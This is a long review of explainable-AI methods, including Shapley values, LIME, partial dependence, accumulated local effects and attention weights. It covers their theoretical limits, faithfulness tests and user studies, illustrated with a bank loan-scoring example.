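The attributions also depend on how the bank stores a feature. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) replaced exact ages with 3, 5 or 10 age bands in a model that predicts income. He proved that, for KernelSHAP, this is equivalent to explaining the original model after rounding the ages of both the person and the background data. Across the bandings, the predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of the 120 people. But for 45% to 94% of them, the attribution for age changed substantially while the predicted class stayed the same. The order of the features hardly changed, so the effect matters most to readers who rely on the size of the attributions.

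### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues think the conditional answer is wrong. They distinguish a fact about the applicant from the number that goes into the program. Someone could enter a different x1 and leave x2 alone, even though the two always agree in real records. In their view, an explanation of the program should describe what happens when one input changes and the others keep their usual distribution, which is the marginal definition. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with the conditional version and used the marginal one as an approximation because it was easier to calculate. According to Janzing and colleagues, the marginal version is the right definition, and efforts to bring it closer to the conditional one are a mistake.

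The main objection to the marginal version is that it runs the model on applicants who could not exist, such as one with a missed payment in the bank's file and none at the credit bureau. The model was not trained on such cases, so its scores for them may be meaningless. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites Aas, Jullum and Løland, who argued that in risk management this practice can produce implausibly large attributions for highly correlated features.

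Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that each side is right for a different purpose. For an applicant who wants to know why a particular bank's model refused them, the attribution should be true to the model. The researchers trained a logistic regression on loans from the lending site LendingClub and ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values. They then set the features to their averages one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking.

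For a model that is a weighted sum of its features, the marginal Shapley value of a feature is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is the feature's weight, xᵢ its value and μᵢ its average. This is how much the model's output falls when the feature moves to its average.

A biologist may care less about the model than about what it reveals about cancer. Chen and colleagues took real data on the activity of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a type of model that tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. The conditional ranking identified more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking did, because it also gave credit to genes that the model had not used. They point out that one can instead fit a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, and then use the marginal version.

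The conditional version can even give credit to a feature the model never received. In another of their examples, a model predicted deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The conditional version gave credit to body mass index, which was not an input but correlates with those features. A regulator could use this to check whether a bank's model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature the bank removed, although Chen and colleagues note that simpler correlation checks can reveal this too.

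Both versions have technical problems. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that the conditional version needs a second model of how the features relate to each other, and errors in that model carry over to the explanation. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2025) argues that Janzing and colleagues' definition also has critical limitations, and proposes new definitions of v(S) that are guaranteed to avoid known faults.

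The marginal version seems the better choice for a loan officer deciding whether to accept a score. A conditional chart could lead her to check a credit bureau record that the model never used. But the two kinds of chart look identical, so she won't know which one she has unless the bank tells her.

### The impossibility theorems

Choosing a definition of "absent" makes the attributions unique, but it does not make them informative about every question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit that applies to a large group of methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients. The methods in this group have two properties:

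- **Complete:** the attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score.
- **Linear:** if a model is the sum of two models, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

When attributions have both properties, no rule for reading them is guaranteed to predict how a model behaves near a given case better than random guessing. This holds for moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks.

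A model with a single feature shows why. Suppose the feature is the share of available credit an applicant uses, and five levels of use are equally common. Three banks have different models, and each wants to explain the risk score of an applicant who uses 50%.

| Credit in use | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 1's risk score | 10 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 10 | 40 |
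| Bank 2's risk score | 10 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Bank 3's risk score | 10 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 10 | 40 |

With the average score as the baseline, every complete method must give credit use an attribution of +20 at all three banks, which is the applicant's score of 60 minus the average of 40. But reducing credit use to 40% would lower the score by 10 at Bank 1, raise it by 10 at Bank 2 and leave it unchanged at Bank 3. The attribution compares the applicant's score with an average over everyone, and a flexible model's scores can vary in almost any way for similar applicants without changing that average.

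Suppose someone sees only the +20 and has to say whether the score would fall. If they say "yes" with probability p, they are right with probability p at Bank 1 and 1 − p at Bank 2. These add up to 1, the same as for a coin flip. The theorem shows that, in a rich enough class of models, no rule based on such attributions can guarantee a higher sum. Linearity helps extend the argument to many features. If a score is the sum of one curve per feature, a linear method can explain each curve separately, and the same ambiguity arises for each.

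The theorem does not apply to a plain scorecard that adds up weighted features, because such a model is not flexible enough. If the loan officer's system were a scorecard of this kind, and the applicant used 20 percentage points more credit than average, the −11 on her chart would mean that each percentage point lowered the score by 0.55 points. The theorem also does not cover LIME or simple gradients, because they are not complete, but these methods have other problems.

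The theorem shows that attributions mislead for some models, but not that they usually do. The three banks' models are strange because risk drops sharply at 70% credit use, which a bank would probably notice and fix. Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result, but any average depends on an assumption about how often each kind of model occurs. Computer tests are needed to measure how often attributions fail on models that people actually train.

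The proposed remedy is to decide what one wants to know and then test the model directly. To find out whether the score would fall if the applicant used 40% of their credit, the bank can change that number and run the model once. The new score is 50, 70 or 60, depending on the bank. A broader question, such as whether any change of up to 10 percentage points would lower the score, takes more runs. Even then, the score could change sharply between two tested values, so a guarantee requires a limit on how fast it can change.

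However, the officer can learn from direct queries only what she thinks to ask, whereas she may notice a feature in a bar chart that she had not considered. She could use the chart to decide what to ask, as long as she relies on the queries for the answer.

*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It compares an explanation to a statistic such as an average, which answers one specific question about a dataset and leaves others unanswered. It therefore argues that researchers should state which question each new method answers.

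Some practitioners think researchers give these limits too much weight. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* accepts many of the criticisms as guidance for research, but calls demanding perfect methods in practice "a sure way to never get anything done". This is a fair reply to anyone who would discard attributions altogether, but it is less convincing when a bank could answer the officer's actual question by running the model once more.

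### Partial dependence when features occur together

The problem of applicants who do not exist also affects partial dependence plots. In the toy model from the previous section, an applicant scores 10 with neither a missed payment (A) nor a short job tenure (B), 30 with only A, 20 with only B, and 60 with both. Suppose half of the applicants have both and half have neither. Every real applicant then scores 10 or 60.

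The partial dependence plot for the missed payment still goes from 15 to 45, as it did when tenure was unrelated to missed payments, because the calculation ignores how features occur together. It averages 10 with 20 to get 15, and 30 with 60 to get 45, but no applicants now have the combinations of features that score 20 and 30.

The scores of 20 and 30 are also arbitrary. The formulas 10 + 50A and 10 + 50B both give every real applicant the same score as the toy model, but the plot for the missed payment would rise by 50 points with the first and stay flat at 35 with the second. No amount of data on past applicants could show which formula was right.

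Averaging only over real applicants does not solve the problem. The curves for the missed payment and short tenure would then both go from 10 to 60, so each fact would appear to account for the whole 50 points.

The size of the error depends on how the model behaves where it has no data. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) notes that models built from decision trees cannot predict values far outside those they learned, which keeps their curves on roughly the right scale. The curves' shape can still be wrong. Apley simulated 200 cases with two nearly identical features, x1 and x2, and an outcome of x1 + x2², then fitted a decision tree to them. At low values of x1, the partial dependence plot was much too high because it included combinations of low x1 and high x2 that never occurred in the data.

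Correlation between features does not always make a partial dependence plot misleading. If the model is a sum of one curve per feature, the plot shows each curve correctly, however strongly the features correlate. Apley also found almost no difference between partial dependence and accumulated local effects for a model of income trained on about 30,000 people from the 1994 US census.

### What accumulated local effects can repair

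Accumulated local effects work well when features vary continuously and are strongly but not perfectly correlated. The altered cases then stay close to real ones, and the data still contain some information about each feature separately. In Apley's simulation, the method recovered the straight line for x1 and the curve for x2 quite accurately. When he repeated the simulation 50 times with neural networks, the method came close to the true curves every time, while many partial dependence plots were too inaccurate to be useful.

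The method cannot fix the problem in the toy example because a yes-or-no feature can't be changed in small steps, only from 0 to 1. That change adds 30 points on average, the same rise as in the partial dependence plot, and that average depends on the same two impossible applicants. *DALE* (2022) uses the model's slope at each real case instead of steps, so it needs no altered cases, but a decision tree or a yes-or-no feature has no useful slope.

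Interactions remain a problem even when the features are continuous, and *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) suggests plotting two features together to reveal them. Accumulated local effects and partial dependence plots also describe the fitted model, including its errors. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (2026) separates the model's systematic errors from the variation between one fitted model and the next, neither of which is visible in a smooth curve from a single model.

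According to *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025), strong correlation between features can also make global rankings based on marginal Shapley values unreliable, while rankings based on conditional Shapley values can make correlated features look much less important than they are. Zhu and Apley propose a related method that ranks features by their accumulated local effects and avoids both problems.

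### Rankings that change when the bank retrains its model

The formulas 10 + 50A and 10 + 50B fit the past equally well, so a bank that retrains its model could end up with either. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are correlated in this way, no global ranking of them can at once match the model, stay the same after retraining and be complete, meaning that it puts every feature in order. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to the sums in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem.

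If two equally good models rank income and debt in opposite orders, one fixed ranking cannot match both. The proof, which a computer has checked, is only four lines long, so most of the substance is in showing when such pairs of models arise. Caraker and colleagues studied a common type of model that adds decision trees one after another. Under idealised assumptions, they derived that, of two highly correlated features, the one chosen first gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much credit as the other, where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.8, that is about 2.8 times as much, even though the two features are equally informative.

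One recommendation is to average each feature's Shapley-based importance over at least 25 retrained models and to report a tie when two features are interchangeable. This suits a regulator who wants to know what matters in lending generally. The loan officer has a score from one model, and an average over others would not explain it. Her chart can be faithful to the current model, but the main reason it shows can still change after the next retraining.

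### Causes of the score and causes of the outcome

Attributions describe causes only in the narrow sense that changing an input to the program changes its output. Janzing and colleagues stress that this is separate from cause and effect in the outside world, where the predicted outcome may even cause the feature. For example, a model can predict flu from sneezing, but the flu causes the sneezing, so stopping the sneezing would not cure the patient.

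*Null importance* (2026) defines a feature X as causally relevant to an outcome Y if setting X to a different value would change the probabilities of Y. Formally, P(Y | do(X = x)) must differ for at least two values of x, where "do" means that someone sets X rather than observing it.

Attributions cannot show how a change in an applicant's behaviour would affect the probability of repayment. Suppose that applicants who pay their bills by direct debit default less often, and that an attribution chart shows direct debit lowering their risk score by 8 points. Direct debit may prevent people from forgetting payments, or organised people may simply be more likely to use it. Either explanation could produce the same data, model and chart. An applicant who sets up a direct debit will get a better score in both cases, but will become more likely to repay only if direct debit itself prevents missed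 payments.

A feature can receive a nonzero attribution even if it has no statistical relationship to the outcome. Suppose that regular income predicts repayment and one-off bonuses do not, but the bank's income figure includes both. A sensible model would subtract the bonus, for example by calculating creditworthiness as total income − bonus, in thousands. If an applicant has a total income of 40, including a bonus of 10, and the averages are 35 and 5, the marginal Shapley values are +5 for income and −5 for the bonus. An officer could easily conclude, wrongly, that people with bonuses are worse borrowers.

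Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists Shapley values, LIME, integrated gradients and partial dependence plots among the methods that give importance to suppressors. Giving them importance is a fault if the reader wants to know what predicts repayment, but −5 is correct if the reader wants to know what the model does, because the model subtracts the bonus.

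An applicant also cannot learn from an attribution what to change, even if he only wants a better score. In the toy model, the missed payment has an attribution of 30, but removing the missed payment would lower the score by 40, and no one can undo a missed payment. In real life, changing one feature often changes another. An applicant with a missed payment and a long tenure scores 30. If he takes a better-paid job, his tenure becomes short and his score rises to 60. Chen and colleagues' loan test changed each feature separately, so it left out such side effects.

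Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023) proved a further limit on using attributions as advice. In general, no method that gives a single attribution can both be robust, meaning that nearly identical applicants get nearly identical explanations, and point towards a change that would get the applicant approved whenever such a change is within reach.

Suppose a bank approves loans of under three years or over seven, and applicants can change the length by up to two and a half years. To show applicants which way to change the length, the attribution must be negative for someone asking for four years, who can only be approved for a shorter loan, and positive for someone asking for six, who can only be approved for a longer one. If the attribution changes gradually, it must be zero somewhere between four and six years. An applicant at that point would learn nothing about what to change, although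 a different length would get the loan approved. One solution is to give several explanations at once, so that this applicant learns that either a shorter or a longer loan would work.

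## Computer tests of whether an explanation matches the model

Researchers find out how often explanations fail on real models by comparing a model's behaviour with what the explanation implies. They have no independent record of why a complex model produced a given output, so each test checks one thing that should be true if the explanation is faithful.

### Deleting and keeping the top features

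If an explanation ranks the features correctly, deleting the top ones should change the prediction a lot, and keeping only those should change it very little. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, used the two standard measures of this. Both start from p, the probability that the model gives to its answer:

comprehensiveness = average over k of [ p(whole input) − p(input without its top k features) ]

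sufficiency = average over k of [ p(whole input) − p(top k features alone) ]

Here k ranges from 1% to 50% of the features. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

The same calculation works for the toy model of loan risk, with scores in place of probabilities. An applicant with a missed payment and a short job tenure scores 60. If an explanation ranks the missed payment first, deleting that feature lowers the score to 20, so comprehensiveness is 40. Keeping only the missed payment lowers the score to 30, a drop of 30, so sufficiency is 30. An explanation that ranked short tenure first would have a comprehensiveness of 30 and a sufficiency of 40, which is worse on both measures. LIME's attributions of 36 and 26 and the Shapley values of 30 and 20 would get identical results because both rank the missed payment first. The measures use only the order of the features,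 so a good result is not evidence that the numbers on the officer's chart are the right size.

Deletion also produces inputs unlike any that the model saw in training. Deleting "cleared" from the case note "rent arrears cleared" leaves a description of an unpaid debt, and deleting "arrears" leaves a phrase that hardly makes sense. If the prediction changes, the model may have relied on the deleted word, or it may handle odd text badly. An explanation could therefore score higher by picking the words whose removal most disrupts the model's predictions than by picking the words the model relied on.

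Measured faithfulness depends partly on how the tester deletes words. Delaunay found that replacing words with a placeholder gave lower comprehensiveness than removing them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, averaged their results over three ways of deleting. Hooker and colleagues (2019) proposed retraining the model on data without the top features, so that the altered inputs would resemble its training data. But the retrained model is not the one the bank uses, and it can learn to rely on whatever features remain.

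The measures can also become uninformative when a model is almost certain of its answers. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, tested models that predict malnutrition from 83 features. For one model, replacing the three top-ranked features with their averages changed the output by about 38%, and so did replacing 82 features. They attribute this to the model's overconfidence, but the same result would appear if only the top three features affected the output. The study has only 253 records, and its overall "trust scores" are hard to use because the formula gives a higher fidelity score when deleting features changes the prediction less, while the text treats a high score as a sign of a faithful explanation.

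### Results for tables of data

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, compared KernelSHAP, LIME and feature ablation on 32 datasets with three types of model. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its average and records how much the prediction changes. Their main measure of faithfulness runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the attributions match how altering the features changes the prediction.

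They grouped the models by accuracy. For cases that every model got right, the groups' average scores were 0.81 to 0.94 for feature ablation, 0.28 to 0.57 for KernelSHAP, and −0.08 to 0.28 for LIME. Feature ablation's higher scores are little evidence that it is the better method, because the measure uses almost the same calculation. On a second measure, which removes features in order of rank, the three methods scored nearly the same.

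LIME's low scores may partly reflect its settings, since Pereira and colleagues used only 200 samples per case and a narrow neighbourhood. Its scores tended to be even lower for cases that every model got wrong. This is a serious weakness in a decision support system, because an officer most needs to see what the model did in those cases.

LIME did better on stability. When the researchers changed the inputs slightly, its attributions moved by 0.12 to 0.45 on average, compared with 0.99 to 1.40 for KernelSHAP. But a stable explanation isn't necessarily faithful, since a chart that showed the same bars for every applicant would be perfectly stable.

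### Changing one feature in near-equivalent models

In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) shifted features by a fixed amount instead of relying only on deletion. They trained 85 models on each of two datasets, Californian house prices and red wine quality ratings. They kept the models whose error was within 15% of the lowest, which left 16 for housing and 27 for wine. The table shows how often two of their checks failed.

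| Failure | Housing, SHAP | Housing, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the top-ranked feature does not move the prediction more than shifting the bottom-ranked one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| The top two attributions are out of proportion to the features' effects | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

A random ranking would fail the first check about half the time, so both methods' rankings do contain information about the models. They do much worse on the wine data, which contains 11 correlated chemical measurements. The second row is more worrying for an officer who reads the lengths of the bars, because even on the easier dataset SHAP's top two attributions were out of proportion about half the time. Between 26% and 33% of low-ranked features still noticeably changed the prediction or the explanation when shifted.

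Spieker and colleagues point out that an explanation can fail the check even when the explanation method is working correctly. Suppose a scorecard gives a lot of weight to the share of available credit in use, and an applicant uses exactly the average share. The marginal Shapley value for credit use is then zero, because the method compares the applicant with the average. Changing credit use would still move the score a lot, so a correct Shapley value would fail the check. The failure rates are still a fair warning against reading the chart as a guide to what would happen if a feature changed.

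The near-equivalent models also show what might happen when a bank retrains its model. For the same case, SHAP gave different top features for the two models in 10% to 12% of pairs, and LIME did so in at most 3%. If such a difference reflected how the models behave, each model should be more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model is. For SHAP, this was false in 66% to 76% of the pairs with different top features. A new main reason after retraining therefore need not mean that the model's behaviour has changed much.

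### Separating real changes from noise

In a November 2026 study of age bands, Patel repeatedly ran KernelSHAP and LIME on unchanged data to measure how much their random sampling alone changed the attributions. Replacing exact ages with bands changed KernelSHAP's attribution for age by 2.4 to 59 times as much as rerunning the method did. LIME's attribution changed more than it did from rerunning in only two of the six bandings, both of which had just three age bands.

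This does not make LIME more reliable, because its attributions varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as KernelSHAP's from one run to the next, which makes a small effect easy to miss. The banding also slightly changed the model's score, which KernelSHAP's attributions must add up to, so some of the change in them was appropriate.

Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users how well LIME's simple model fits the complex one. In Patel's experiment, the typical fit stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 on a scale where 1 is perfect, even for the banding that clearly changed LIME's attribution for age, so displaying the fit would not have alerted anyone to the change.

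### Randomising the model's weights

In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues tested explanations by replacing the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers and comparing the heatmaps from before and after. A network with random weights no longer recognises anything, so a faithful heatmap should change. Heatmaps from plain gradients did change, but those from some popular methods hardly did. They mostly traced the edges of objects, which are in the photograph regardless of what the network has learned. Such a heatmap can look convincing because the outline of a bird seems a good reason to answer "bird".

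The randomisation test can expose an unfaithful method, but a method can pass without being faithful if its explanations respond to the weights in some arbitrary way. The test is also less useful for loan models. LIME and KernelSHAP use only the model's scores, which change when the model is randomised, so both methods would probably pass however badly they described the original model. Pereira and colleagues list randomisation among the established checks but left it out of their benchmark because it is mainly useful for deep neural networks.

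### Planting a known rule

A tester who plants a rule in the model's task knows the right explanation in advance. Delaunay did this with language models that return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. The models read routine medical notes along with an instruction such as to classify the patient as needing immediate care if the note mentions the code word "saffron". Without the rule, the models gave these notes a probability of immediate care below 2%. If a model followed the rule, the code word was therefore almost certainly the reason, and a faithful explanation should rank it first.

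Some rules used several code words, all of which appeared in the note. The table shows the share of top-ranked words that were code words, averaged over six models.

| Rule | Removing one word at a time | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 95–100% | 95–100% | 95–100% |
| Either of two words | 64% | 74% | 97–99% |
| Any of three words | 66% | 49% | 97–99% |
| Both of two words | 96–97% | 96–97% | 96–97% |

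Removing one word at a time fails when a text contains two words and either is enough to trigger the answer. The remaining word still triggers it, so neither seems to matter. Shapley values avoid this by also considering cases in which both words are absent. The word added first gets all the credit, so averaging over both orders gives each word half.

But each word also gets half if the rule requires both words, so a doctor who saw two equal bars could not tell whether removing one fact would change the answer. Four runs of the model can settle this, using the formula

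v(both words) − v(first word only) − v(second word only) + v(neither word)

With probabilities of 0 and 1, the result is −1 for an "either" rule and +1 for a "both" rule. On the real models, this calculation gave the correct sign in 98% to 100% of cases.

Delaunay also asked other language models to predict how one of the tested models would respond to new notes. Ten of the notes contained only one of two required words. One predictor got all ten wrong when it had only Shapley values, and all ten right when it also had the sign of the interaction. Two of the four predictors improved little or not at all when given the sign.

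A planted rule is much simpler than anything a credit model learns from thousands of past applicants, so passing this test is a minimum requirement. The tester also has to confirm that the model follows the rule. The smallest model followed it at most 7% of the time, compared with 85% to 96% for models with at least three billion weights. Even the larger models often reacted to "velvetwood" when the code word was "velvet".

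### Comparing methods with one another

Without a planted rule, researchers can at least check whether different methods agree. Krishna and colleagues reported in 2022 that methods often disagree about the same prediction, and that practitioners resolve the disagreements with improvised rules of thumb. Patel, citing this work in 2026, adds that readers cannot tell whether a difference between explanations is meaningful or an artefact.

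Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. For the toy applicant, LIME attributes 36 points to the missed payment, the Shapley value is 30, and removing the missed payment lowers the score by 40. All three numbers are correct because they measure different things. Agreement between methods is also only weak evidence that they are right, because LIME and KernelSHAP both run the model on altered cases and could share the errors this causes. When methods disagree, a bank that has several available can pick the explanation it likes best.

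### The dispute over attention

Researchers used several of these tests in a debate about attention weights. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) proposed that if the weights are a faithful explanation, they should correlate with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested recurrent networks, an older type of model that reads a text word by word and keeps a running summary.

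Neither condition held consistently. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, the correlation between the weights and the gradients averaged 0.37 for film reviews and only 0.08 to 0.13 for posts about baseball and hockey. To test the second condition, the researchers kept the rest of the trained network fixed and searched for other weights that gave the same prediction. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the model's output was 0.01 both times. Randomly shuffling the weights for that review changed the output by a median of 0.006.

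The case note "rent arrears cleared" shows how this can happen. Its attention weights were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and its values were 0.1, 1.0 and −0.5. Weights of 0, 0.51 and 0.49 give almost exactly the same output, but a display of those weights would highlight "arrears" and "cleared" instead of "rent".

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. They objected that the component that computes the weights is trained together with the rest of the network, so inserting different weights by hand does not show that any trained model would produce them. They also argued that an explanation need not be the only one. The model reduces each film review, which averages 179 words in the data, to a single number, so many sets of weights will give the same result.

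They then trained complete models to make the same predictions with different attention. They found such models, but the weights differed less from the originals than those found by Jain and Wallace. To test whether the original weights carried useful information, they gave these weights to a simpler model that processed each word separately. In identifying diabetes from hospital notes, this model scored 0.753 on a scale from 0 to 1 with the original weights, 0.503 with the alternative weights and 0.404 with equal weights. For a task about types of anaemia, however, the original and alternative weights worked equally well.

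These results show that attention weights are not arbitrary, but not that a highlighted word caused the prediction, because weights can be useful to a second model without explaining the first. Attention was also largely unnecessary in two news and discussion datasets that Jain and Wallace had used. Forcing all the weights to be equal hardly reduced accuracy, so Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded those datasets as unsuitable for settling the question.

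In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) compared the effect of setting a model's largest attention weight to zero with that of removing another weight at random. Removing the largest weight tended to have a larger effect, which is some evidence that attention weights indicate importance. But in the vast majority of cases, removing it did not change the model's decision. Serrano and Smith found this surprising because the models typically divided their attention among ten or fewer sentences.

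Later work narrowed the disagreement. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, suggested that recurrent networks cause much of the problem because their representation of each word also contains information from the rest of the text. They reported that attention became more faithful when they trained the networks to preserve more information about each word. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tested Wiegreffe and Pinter's training method on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the method did not produce alternative weights. Finding such weights in simple classification tasks is therefore weak evidence about attention in general.

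### Attention combined with gradients

Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show whether a feature raised or lowered the model's confidence. Liu and colleagues measured how often this misleads by deleting the feature an explanation ranked highest and checking whether the model's confidence moved in the direction the explanation implied. They also multiplied each attention weight by its gradient, which supplies the missing sign.

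| Task | Wrong direction, attention alone | Wrong direction, attention × gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Rating reviews | 31% | 2% |
| Sorting news articles | 28% | 3% |
| Answering questions about images | 40% | 6% |

The usual deletion measures had largely missed this problem. They average over many features, which can hide an error in the most important one.

A better match with the model does not always mean a better match with what experts look for. *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (Chung, Won and colleagues, 2025) compared heatmaps with boxes that medical experts drew around diseased areas in four sets of images. Heatmaps from Chefer and colleagues' gradient-weighted method overlapped with the boxes more than plain attention maps did in 13 of 16 comparisons, but in 10 of the 16, the brightest point fell inside the box more often with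 plain attention. Overlap and brightest-point location both measure plausibility. If a model relied on a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, a faithful heatmap would highlight the label and miss the box.

Fan and colleagues (March 2026) made the most direct recent comparison of explanation methods' faithfulness on medical records. They trained three models on each of three tasks: predicting death, length of hospital stay, and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Six of the nine model-task pairs used attention. They scored each explanation method by comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency), using about 1,000 samples.

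Chefer and colleagues' method beat integrated gradients in four of the six pairs with attention, and every other method in at least five. LIME did worst overall and lost to random highlighting in three of the nine pairs. Its explanations used only 200 samples each. More samples might have helped, but would have slowed an already slow method. KernelSHAP and integrated gradients beat random highlighting in all nine pairs.

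Fan and colleagues did not test plain attention weights, so their result does not support the attention displays that Jain and Wallace criticised. A hospital cannot cite it to justify a screen that simply highlights the words with the largest weights.

The evidence for the winning method is promising but limited. It was tested on only six pairs from one hospital database, and it beat integrated gradients on four and lost on two, which could be luck. The scores also depend on deletion, which has the weaknesses already described. The method did poorly with one model that predicted length of stay correctly only 24% of the time, compared with about 58% for the other two. Higher scores on such measures also have not reliably meant more useful explanations for professionals.

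### Explanations that mislead by design

People can also make explanations misleading on purpose. In 2020 Slack and colleagues showed that someone can build a biased model for which LIME and SHAP produce harmless-looking explanations. In the same year Pruthi and colleagues built models that used information such as gender while their attention weights highlighted other information. Displays of these weights misled people into thinking that a gender-biased model did not rely on gender.

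Patel cites more recent work by Hwang and colleagues showing that routine choices in preparing data, such as grouping ages, can shift SHAP's results enough to make a discriminatory model appear neutral. Someone could make such a choice innocently, so an auditor cannot infer bad intent from a misleading chart.

An auditor can use a suspicious explanation as a reason to investigate, but should not clear a model because its explanations look harmless. This applies especially when the company under audit produced the charts and chose the method, background data and feature format. The auditor needs access to the model itself to run it on realistic applications, compare how it treats different groups, and check whether realistic changes to sensitive information or its likely stand-ins alter the decisions.

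### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. She called a model interpretable if a person can follow its workings, as with a short scorecard or a small set of rules. Her first argument was that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model. If a simple explanation agrees with a model for 90% of applicants, it is wrong about the other 10%, and an officer cannot tell which group a given applicant is in. Tutek and Šnajder describe Rudin's position as strict, in that even a small share of misleading explanations makes the rest untrustworthy.

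One reply is that an explanation can leave things out without being false. A Shapley value of 30 for the missed payment is exactly correct as an average over the two orders, although it does not show how the model treats other applicants. This reply is logically stronger than it is useful in practice, because the officer can still draw a false conclusion from a correct number. Another reply is to apply the standard we use for people. Lipton suggested in 2016 that we can trust a model that makes mistakes if humans would make mistakes on the same cases. That is a reason to trust the model's decisions, but an officer still needs to know whether the explanation describes them correctly.

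Rudin also argued that when the data consist of meaningful features, as loan files do, interpretable models are often as accurate as complex ones, or nearly so. If many different models predict almost equally well, a simple one may well be among them. Spieker and colleagues' two datasets give limited evidence on this. All the models within 15% of the lowest error were combinations of many decision trees, and none of the linear models came that close. However, the 85 candidates did not include short rule lists or single small trees, so the result does not rule out an accurate interpretable model.

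Another objection is that Rudin's proposal is harder to apply to photographs and free text, where a single pixel or word means little by itself. An interpretable type of model, such as a weighted sum, can also grow too large to understand, for example when it has several hundred terms.

These objections matter less when a lender's model uses only a few meaningful features. The toy model's four possible scores fit in a small table, which would show the officer that this applicant scores 60 and would score 20 without the missed payment. An attribution could add no information to that table. With six yes-or-no features, the full table would have 64 rows, so the bank would need a simpler model that fits on the screen. It could measure how much accuracy the simpler model loses before deciding whether to use it.

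## Experiments on whether non-experts understand the explanations

A faithful explanation helps the loan officer only if she reads it correctly. Her chart shows the adjustments that lead to a score of 43, including 4 points subtracted for a recent application. A researcher could test how well she understands the model by showing her a new applicant and asking her to predict the model's score.

The researcher could also test how well the participant reads the chart by asking whether a statement, such as "without the recent application, the score would have been 47", is true, false or impossible to judge from the chart. This statement is impossible to judge because a Shapley value is an average over many combinations of features. Finally, the researcher could ask the participant how well she thinks she understands the model, and compare her answer with her test results.

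### Predicting the model's output

Prediction tests are easy to design badly. If the officer sees the chart for the applicant whose result she has to predict, she can add up the bars and get 43 without understanding the model. If the model is usually right, she can also do well by ignoring it and guessing which applicants are good.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their experiment to avoid both problems. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They studied 16 examples of a model's predictions, then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. The new cases came without explanations, and the researchers balanced cases the model got right with cases it got wrong.

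One model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Before seeing explanations, students predicted its output correctly about 71% of the time. LIME explanations raised this by 11 percentage points, give or take 9. For a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, LIME's effect was 1 point, give or take 10. The four other kinds of explanation had no clear effect for either model.

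In a variation of the test, students saw an explanation of one case and predicted what the model would do with an altered version of it. Here the only clear gain, 9.5 points, came from explanations that compared the case with a similar known one.

Even the positive results are uncertain. Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons and found 2 significant effects at the usual 5% level, when they could expect about 1 by chance. They also tested each combination of explanation and model on only a handful of students. The LIME result is still modest evidence in the method's favour, given how badly LIME did in several computer tests.

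*CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 335 online participants predicted the output of models with five features. Some practised with signed attributions, which show whether each feature counted for or against the prediction. Others practised with importance scores, which have no negative values, or without any explanation. The results varied between datasets, but people who had practised with explanations generally predicted better than the rest, even when they no longer saw any, so they had learned something about the model.

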